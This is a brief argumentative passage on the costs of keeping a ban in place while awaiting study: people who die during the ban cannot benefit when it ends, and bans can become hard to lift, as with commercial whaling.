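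Waiting does irreversible harm too, because people who die during a ban can't benefit when it ends. A ban can also become hard to lift, as the one on commercial whaling did. Ten years of study is worth the wait only if officials would lift the ban after a good result and keep it after a bad one.
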